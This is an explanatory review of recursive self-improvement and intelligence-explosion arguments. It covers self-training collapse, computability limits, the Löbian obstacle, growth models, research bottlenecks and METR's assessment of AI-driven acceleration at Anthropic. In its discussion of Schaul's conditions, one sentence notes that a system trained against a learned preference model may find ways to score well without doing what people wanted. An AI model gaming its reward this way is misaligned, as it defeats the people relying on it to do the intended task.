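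An imperfect filter may not be enough, however. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) followed four families of programming models through five rounds of training on their own code, using various kinds of review to decide which code to keep. Every model ended below its starting score on two benchmarks. The reviews changed how far the scores fell, but neither self-review nor outside checks prevented the decline.

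Even a reward from an outside grader does not guarantee steady improvement. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with different random seeds and with a smaller model.

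The problems and the grader did not change, so neither explains the fall. Lin thinks the model first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards. In chains of ten short training runs, the 7-billion-parameter model's final score averaged 11.8 percent under the original method. When Lin stopped each run shortly after its expected peak and carried the best version forward, the final score averaged 22.2 percent, though across only three chains. Lin also found that gains on the training problems did not carry over to harder ones, so saving the best version does not guarantee broader ability.

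### Levels of computability

Lu's main theorem concerns a system that can rewrite everything about itself, including the part that does the rewriting. C(A) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with unlimited time and memory and the help of A, where A is whatever outside source of answers the system can consult. Lu proves that self-revision never lets the system solve a problem outside C(A). One program can simulate the first version, carry out each revision it makes, and continue by simulating the result, so this program can solve anything that the whole series of versions can.

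Chen and colleagues take the result to mean that repeated self-revision cannot produce the "qualitative capability jump" that stories about RSI assume. Lu claims less in the revised paper, writing that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement, and gives the example of a program that saves more and more answers in a table. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, but the program never leaves its original class.

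This class, or level, is also broad. Even without any outside source, it contains every problem that any computer can solve, so all the progress in software since the first computers has happened within it.

If humans are on the same level as computers, they went from stone tools to quantum theory without leaving that level, and the theorem is no reason to expect less of machines. The theorem would matter if humans were on a higher level. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could prove, so human thought is not computable. If he is right, a self-revising program could never acquire every human ability. Most logicians reject his argument because it assumes that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent. Lu also notes that the undecidability of the halting problem does not show that people can solve it, or that useful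 improvement requires people.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

A system that accepts only proven improvements would avoid being misled by a bad test. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, works this way. One part of the machine carries out its current tasks. Another part starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its environment and the rewards it should collect. It searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would earn more expected reward than continuing to search, even counting the better rewrites that further search might find. When it finds one, the machine rewrites itself, and the rewrite may include the proof searcher. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a "proven" improvement can make the machine worse.

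The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These might include statements that certain rewrites are improvements. The machine would have to pass up those rewrites, but it could still make others. A more practical obstacle is that most useful improvements depend on facts that nobody has put into axioms. For example, nobody can prove in advance that a new network design will translate Finnish better, because that depends on facts about Finnish.

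*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang do, that no general procedure can judge every proposed change correctly. Its proof uses a candidate program that first runs the procedure on itself, then performs badly if the procedure accepts it and well if the procedure rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The limit does not apply if the aim is only to find which of a finite list of candidates scores best in a test of fixed length. Developers usually settle for something like this.

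A different difficulty arises when a machine wants to build a successor that also relies on proofs. *Löb's theorem* concerns any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P

Suppose a machine takes only actions that T proves safe. To give general approval to a successor that follows the same rule, it would have to prove in T, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including deleting the machine's own memory. If T is sound, it can't prove this, so the machine can't give its successor general approval.

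In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle". A machine can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because the stronger system can contain an axiom that the weaker one is reliable. But then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the one before. A machine that started with ten such axioms, each about the system below it, could approve only ten generations this way.

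Each way around the obstacle has a drawback. The successor could submit a proof for each action to the original checker, but then the checker could never be replaced. A machine could also accept strong evidence instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can learn to trust its own later judgements. Human engineers build better tools by testing them, though they have never proved that their own reasoning is sound. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its changes, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from improving, but it lacks the certainty that Schmidhuber wanted.

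### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The system needs a signal that is informative enough to learn from and that continues to match what an outside observer would count as improvement.
- **Coverage.** Its experience must remain broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
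- **Capacity.** It needs enough memory and computing power.

In Schaul's example, a system contains a proof checker and a list of unproved mathematical statements, and earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. It can also add its own smaller results and use them later. In time it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, without outside help. Zenil and colleagues would not call this system closed, because the checker's verdict does not depend on the model, but they agree with Schaul that this kind of process can work.

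Coverage can fail even when all the feedback is correct. In an example from Lu's paper, a system is trying to learn a rule about numbers written in binary. Two candidates are "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and "the third digit from the right is 1". For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), both rules give the answers no, yes and yes, so a system that tested only these three could not tell which rule was right. Testing the number 1 (001) would distinguish them, because only the first rule gives yes.

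Schaul's conditions help to locate the problem in each of the cases above:

| Case | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing chess | None |
| Factoring a number | None at 200 digits; capacity for much longer numbers |
| A coin toss or a private choice that the system cannot observe | Feedback |
| Retraining on unfiltered output | Feedback first, then coverage as rare cases disappear |
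| Lin's programming models | Coverage |
| A Gödel machine | Feedback, for improvements that it cannot prove; capacity, if finding a proof takes too long |

Lu's theorem does not appear in the table because a system can stay in one computability class and still meet all three conditions.

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet for a general-purpose AI. Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing method of training language models provided good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text but does not take it beyond that text. Human preferences match what people want, but they come from outside the system. A learned model of those preferences can run inside the system, but the system may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and it has no way to correct the feedback that lets it do so.

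An AI that does research would not have to be a closed system, however. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system can need little human help and still run experiments, read instruments and detect its own errors. Such an AI would learn about the world only as fast as its experiments produced results.

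## How ceilings and diminishing returns shape growth

An AI that runs its own experiments is not a closed system, but each round of improvement may still bring smaller gains than the last. How far it improves depends on how quickly those gains shrink, and they can shrink for reasons unrelated to any upper limit on intelligence.

### Three worked sequences

Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1 and gains 0.5 in its first round of self-improvement, 0.25 in the next, 0.125 in the one after that, and so on. Another system starts at the same level and gains 50 percent in every round. A third would also gain 50 percent a round, but a ceiling at 1,000 damps its growth as it gets closer:

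next level = level + 0.5 × level × (1 − level ÷ 1,000)

| Rounds completed | Halving gains | Steady 50% gains | 50% gains under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| 20 | just under 2 | 3,325 | 879 |
| 30 | just under 2 | 191,751 | 999.8 |

The system with halving gains never passes 2, even though nothing in the example limits how intelligent a system can be. The system under the ceiling ends up nearly a thousand times as capable as it began. After ten rounds it is only about 4 percent behind the system without a ceiling, so someone who saw only those rounds could easily miss the ceiling.

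A system can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. If it starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, it passes 2 after three rounds and eventually passes every level, although it needs 12,366 rounds to pass 10.

### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of RSI treat improvement as continuous and use a single equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is capability, k is a constant, and r describes the returns to improvement. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^r, but the next doubling also has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

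| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

For any r above 1, the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach this point. The date is only the time by which some factor missing from the model must have begun to limit growth.

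The equation also never levels off, whatever the value of r. Ord notes that this results from its simple form, and that more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. No value of r reproduces the system with halving gains, so anyone who fits this equation to data has already assumed that improvement will not stop.

To see what determines r, Ord starts from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

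rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. Now let A be the efficiency with which AI researchers use computing power. A fixed stock of computers, C, can then do C × A units of research labour, and substituting this for L gives

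r = 1 + λ − β

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If AIs do the research, r is 1.2 and each doubling is quicker than the last, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before. If β is 0.8 instead, r is only 0.8 even with AI researchers. Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of research labour, since nothing in it makes the AIs more intelligent.

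Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If capability A improves at a rate of A × log A, it eventually exceeds every exponential curve but is finite at every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, despite his association with the word "singularity", thought this kind of growth more plausible than growth that reaches infinity.

### Why generation time matters

The growth equation assumes that every gain helps immediately. In practice, developers have to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. The time one round of improvement takes is called its *generation time*. Ord shows that accounting for this delay changes which processes can have a singularity.

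Suppose each round takes a month and adds the square of the current capability, which corresponds to r = 2. Starting from 1, the system reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five months. This growth is explosive, but capability is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have happened, each adding a finite amount. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after one month, when the system that improves in rounds has only doubled.

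Ord proves that a process made up of rounds has a singularity only if capability grows without bound and the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fit into two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but a hundred of them take 5.2 years, a million take 14.4 years, and the total has no limit. No gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity in the second case, while adding just 1 to capability each round is enough in the first.

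In a scenario that Solomonoff described in 1985, AIs take over the research that keeps computers getting faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the process reaches a singularity after four years. But if no new generation of chips can take less than a month, then after five doublings the pace settles at one doubling a month. Computers still get 4,096 times faster every year, without reaching a singularity, until something else stops the growth.

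Yudkowsky describes how much the time between generations of neutrons mattered in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of them emerged after a delay and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

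Human population growth also shows why a model that ignores generation times can mislead. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model whose curve fitted past population growth and reached infinity in 2026. The world now has about eight billion people. Growth slowed mainly because families got smaller, but the curve would have failed anyway, since people cannot have children at ever younger ages.

### From human speed to saturation

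Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise a scaffold in seconds, but developing a better way to train a new model takes months, and some hardware improvements take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so he expects their gains to run out if the rest stays the same.

He describes four phases that an intelligence explosion might go through if each round multiplies capability by a constant factor:

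1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The system with 50 percent gains and a ceiling of 1,000 illustrates the later phases if its first round takes a year, each later round takes 20 percent less time than the last, and no round can take less than a month. It reaches a level of 5 after nearly three years. Twenty months later it is at 119, and the rounds have almost reached their minimum length. It rises to 879 in the next eight months and then almost stops growing. The third phase hardly appears because the ceiling begins to slow growth soon after the rounds stop shortening. With a ceiling of a million, the system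 would grow by almost 50 percent a month for more than a year.

People inside such a process would find it hard to tell where it was heading. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be finite at every date, though the early months might look like the approach to a singularity. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the growth equation. He also warns that growth can be dangerous without being explosive. If AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

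### Conditions that would rule out a runaway

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions under which capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. They write capability as I. If it always improves at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, then it becomes infinite within

I₀^(1−p) ÷ (a × (p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. From a level of 1, with a equal to 0.5 a year, this gives at most 20 years when p is 1.1 and at most 4 years when p is 1.5. If improvement is never faster than this expression with p at or below 1, and a stays bounded, capability never becomes infinite.

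They then add physical limits. A data centre's power supply, memory and connections limit how much information it can process each second. If φ is this limit and Φ(I) is how much improvement a given amount of processing yields at capability I, then

rate of improvement ≤ Φ(I) × φ

A fixed power supply keeps φ below some maximum, but this rules out a runaway only if Φ also does not grow too fast, a requirement known as the Osgood condition. If Φ grows in proportion to I, the condition holds and a runaway is impossible. If Φ grows as I², these equations still allow a runaway in a data centre with a fixed power supply, because the AI would get more improvement out of each bit it processed as it became more capable.

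Jafari and colleagues get their continuous equations by letting the time between rounds shrink to zero. Ord questions this assumption, and with a minimum generation time there is no singularity even when p is above 1. The capability scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend causes a further problem, because capability on this scale can never become infinite, whatever p is, although its rate of change might. The scale measures logarithmically how far an AI's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible error. If errors now average ten times the minimum, capability can rise by only ln 10, or about 2.3 units.

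### The proportionality thesis

Whether the returns are high enough for an explosion depends on facts about AI research. Chalmers's argument relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in the same proportion. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. If each round takes the same amount of time, intelligence grows exponentially.

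Thorstad objects that Chalmers's main evidence, the comparison between Turing and an average person, is a single data point from the earliest years of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Returns could have been high then and fallen later. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work, and it is not obvious that the computers he designed could design anything themselves.

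Both objections are good, but RSI does not depend on the thesis. The system under the ceiling violates the thesis from the first round and still becomes nearly a thousand times as capable. The thesis also does not guarantee fast growth. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years.

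### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He attributes this decline to the remaining problems being harder, not to the researchers, so he expects AI researchers to face a similar decline.

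Returns would probably diminish, but the growth equation already allows for this through β. The outcome depends on whether AI research labour grows fast enough to compensate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a measure that exceeds 1 when labour does grow fast enough, though the data are limited.

Bostrom's argument for an explosion in *Superintelligence* uses a different equation:

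rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the amount of optimisation power needed for each unit of improvement. Once the AI does this work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, r is 1. Bostrom considers the case where recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so r is 2. He bases this case partly on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant.

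Thorstad replies that it did not. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips doubling on schedule rose eighteenfold. This correction matters less than it seems to, because a doubling adds far more transistors to a recent chip than to an early one. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors added each year rose about three-millionfold over the period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 170,000. If AI research effort grew in step with transistor counts, r for transistors would be about 1.8 instead of 2.

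Thorstad's stronger objection is that adding transistors does not increase intelligence proportionately. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo ratings, but each fixed gain in Elo has still required multiplying the computing power.

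Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this problem as the argument for a fizzle. Suppose w units of thinking produce only log w units of improvement. In base 2, an input of 1,024 units produces an improvement of 10. If the AI adds these 10 units to its original 1,024, the improvement rises only to 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing.

His counterargument comes from human evolution. If each step had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He admits that this is very oversimplified, and the argument does not show what happens beyond the human level. He also points out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make such changes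 to itself, so the feedback should be stronger than in human history, but this does not show how much stronger.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion but accepts that recursive self-improvement happens. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he calls it "absolutely a real thing" but expects that improving one part of a system will make another part the bottleneck. He made his case at length in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

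One of Chollet's premises is that intelligence is always specialised. No method beats chance across all possible problems, and a mind needs a suitable body, upbringing and environment, so nobody can make it much more intelligent by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has regularities, and some methods exploit more of them than others. A program that always gives a coin a 73 percent chance of landing heads works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of

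(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

and so adapts to a coin with any bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 67 percent. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which the rule cannot. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience, but this does not imply that it needs enough to slow it down much.

Chollet also argues that if the brain determined what people could achieve, those with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and they do not. Yudkowsky answers that people's brains are all very similar. Even the most brilliant person's brain was nowhere near a hundred times the normal size or ten thousand times as fast, so we can learn little about what such a mind could do by comparing people. Yudkowsky's reply weakens Chollet's evidence, but it is not evidence that such a mind would be powerful.

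Chollet's most direct argument against recursive self-improvement is that no individual person can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. In his view, civilisation as a whole does this over a long time, and a single AI would be no more able to do it alone. Yudkowsky points out that this depends on a general claim that no single agent can get much further than civilisation at any problem, and that AlphaGo Zero did so at Go in three days. He also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Both examples are games with clear rules, so they refute the general claim but not a narrower one about AI research. Chollet's argument also leaves open the possibility that many AIs working together could do what one could not.

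Finally, Chollet claims that self-improving systems such as science, investment and military empires show linear growth or level off. Yudkowsky counters that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people have found ways around its bottlenecks. He largely accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of passing knowledge between human brains. If he is wrong about the cause, science supports Chollet, because it is the closest example we have of a large research effort that improves its own tools.

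### How much a bottleneck slows research

Thorstad gives a simple calculation. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster but the other tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ f)

where s is the share of the time that goes on work that cannot speed up, and f is the factor by which everything else does.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes a guess that fits this formula. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still have to wait for ordinary computers, and suggests that progress might be 50 times as fast. This implies that about 2 percent of the present work cannot speed up. With Thorstad's illustrative 10 percent, progress would be 9.9 times as fast. Nobody has measured the actual share, but either speed-up would be large.

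*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible obstacles, which are shortages of human labour and of computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. The remedy depends on which of these is in short supply. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more efficient AIs do more research with the same computers, but only more capable AIs reduce the share of tasks that people have to do. If AIs only become more efficient, millions of AI researchers could therefore be left waiting for a few people to finish the remaining tasks.

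### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The share of work that cannot speed up may change. Researchers with more time to think could run fewer experiments and choose them better. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and the scarce input limits output.

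Whitfill and Wu (2025) show why this matters for RSI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assuming that AIs can do everything human researchers do but that the supply of computing power is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when r is above 1, as in Jones's model with AI researchers. If σ is below 1, even unlimited AI researchers produce only limited research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

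The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responded by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes.

In the basic version of the model, σ is 2.58, which means that when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee. This suggests that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

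But an experiment may be useful only if it is close in size to the largest current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure research computing power by how many such experiments it could run. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models become a hundred times bigger, each experiment costs ten times as much. With this measure, they estimate that σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

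| Test | σ for computing power | σ for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these tests as qualitatively similar to their main results. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which by their definition means that researchers and computing power are complements. The case for substitution therefore depends partly on how one calculates the price of computing power.

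The data for large experiments have a more serious weakness. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The employee numbers also include people who do no research.

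Better data might show which version fits the past, but AI could change how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones stays the same. DeepMind, for example, derived the rule behind Chinchilla from hundreds of mostly smaller models. If AI researchers were better than people at finding such rules, they could learn more from the same computers, and the shortage of large experiments would matter less.

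## What the dispute implies for AI forecasts

Most AI forecasts estimate when a system will reach a certain level, such as being able to do all the work of an AI researcher. The upper-bound objection says that growth eventually reaches a ceiling, but a ceiling well above that level would make almost no difference to the forecast.

### How a ceiling changes the date

Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which

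growth rate = k × (1 − level ÷ ceiling)

and capability doubles every year while the ceiling is far away. Suppose also that a system at level 10 could replace human AI researchers.

| Ceiling | Years to reach 10 | Level after 7 years | Level after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 56 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 126 | 7,662 |

Raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 makes the system 77 times as capable after 15 years, but the system reaches the human level only about seven weeks sooner. A ceiling delays human-level capability by years only when it is barely above that level.

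For the same reason, early data cannot show where the ceiling is. At level 5, the system grows at 95 percent of its unlimited rate if the ceiling is 100, and at 99.95 percent if it is 10,000. An analyst would have to distinguish growth of about 93 percent a year from growth of almost 100 percent, and measurements of AI progress are far too rough for that. Changes in effort can also hide the effect of a lower ceiling, as would happen if a company's spending raised k by 5 percent over the same period.

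*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world will all slow AI down at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". It predicts that AI will probably peak at the level of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything people have written. One reader agreed that progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above the human level.

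The phrase "give or take a magnitude" matters a great deal because a ceiling ten times the human level, which would be 100 in the example, would hardly delay anything. A single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth in the long run, as the post says, but a forecaster needs to know whether it takes effect before the system reaches the level in question. The post cites an estimate that high-quality text would run out within a year. Models have kept improving since then, partly because developers began to train them on problems with checkable answers.

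### When a test runs out

A flat line on a chart of AI progress may mean only that models are getting full marks on the test.

METR's *time horizon* has a less obvious version of this problem. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes most of them, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, and the results may fit a horizon of 30 hours about as well as one of 300.

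*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned of this measurement limit when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. That was already close to METR's maximum, because longer tasks are expensive to build and check. METR has since described estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. It therefore needs harder tasks, but the unreliable estimates are not evidence that AI has reached a ceiling or that an intelligence explosion has begun.

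*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even a model with an infinite time horizon might be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas, and another system might do much harder computer work with less computing power.

Forecasters who extend the trend have to allow for this. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a period when horizons were doubling every three and a half months, and concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the fast pace is temporary, artificial general intelligence is on track for the late 2020s, or models will saturate the tests without being generally intelligent.

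### How far away the limits might be

Since the growth curve does not show where the ceiling is, forecasters have to estimate it in some other way. One method is to compare AI with the brain, which can learn to do research with an amount of computation that we can estimate. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, a person's first 30 years take about 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the first AI that can replace researchers takes 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, better algorithms could reduce the computation needed for training at least a thousandfold before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

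*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years, or about eight months if AI made research ten times as fast. The time needed depends heavily on how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second gives two to ten and a half years at the ordinary rate.

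The comparison with human learning might overstate the room for improvement, because evolution prepared the brain before birth. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes this point, comparing evolution to the training a model receives before developers adapt it to a new task. Counting some of evolution's work as part of human learning would make that learning look less efficient. But the comparison might also understate the room for improvement, since nobody has shown that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

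Some parts of an AI system have much closer limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If AI is good at improving kernels but not at designing new ways to learn, progress may speed up for a while and then slow down, even if the overall limit on AI is remote.

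A limit on software would not rule out other feedback loops. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers loops that run through algorithms, chip technology and the wider industrial base that produces chips. A system that had perfected its algorithms could still become more capable by helping to design and manufacture better chips, although this would take longer.

Such estimates are most useful for judging how far rapid growth could go. Whether that growth begins depends on the returns to AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and significantly speed up progress.

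### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The speed of AI progress does not prove whether AI is improving itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number whose role is similar to that of k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. If it is above 1, the effects of each small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can exceed 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1.

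Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All of that acceleration could have come from people inventing a better kind of model rather than from AI improving itself.

Figures from AI companies show more directly how much of the work AI does. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But eight times as much code does not imply eight times as much progress, because code is easy to produce in quantity.

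Anthropic also rates how much Claude contributes to each piece of its AI research. It reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude models made the ratings, so the ratings could contain the same misjudgements that Claude makes in its research. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the same data include no research tasks that Claude completed fully on its own.

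### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In May 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was still too early to tell whether AI was speeding up AI progress. The best outside evidence since then comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

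The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

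Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Allowing for such problems, METR judges that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the speed-up might be smaller than it looks because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

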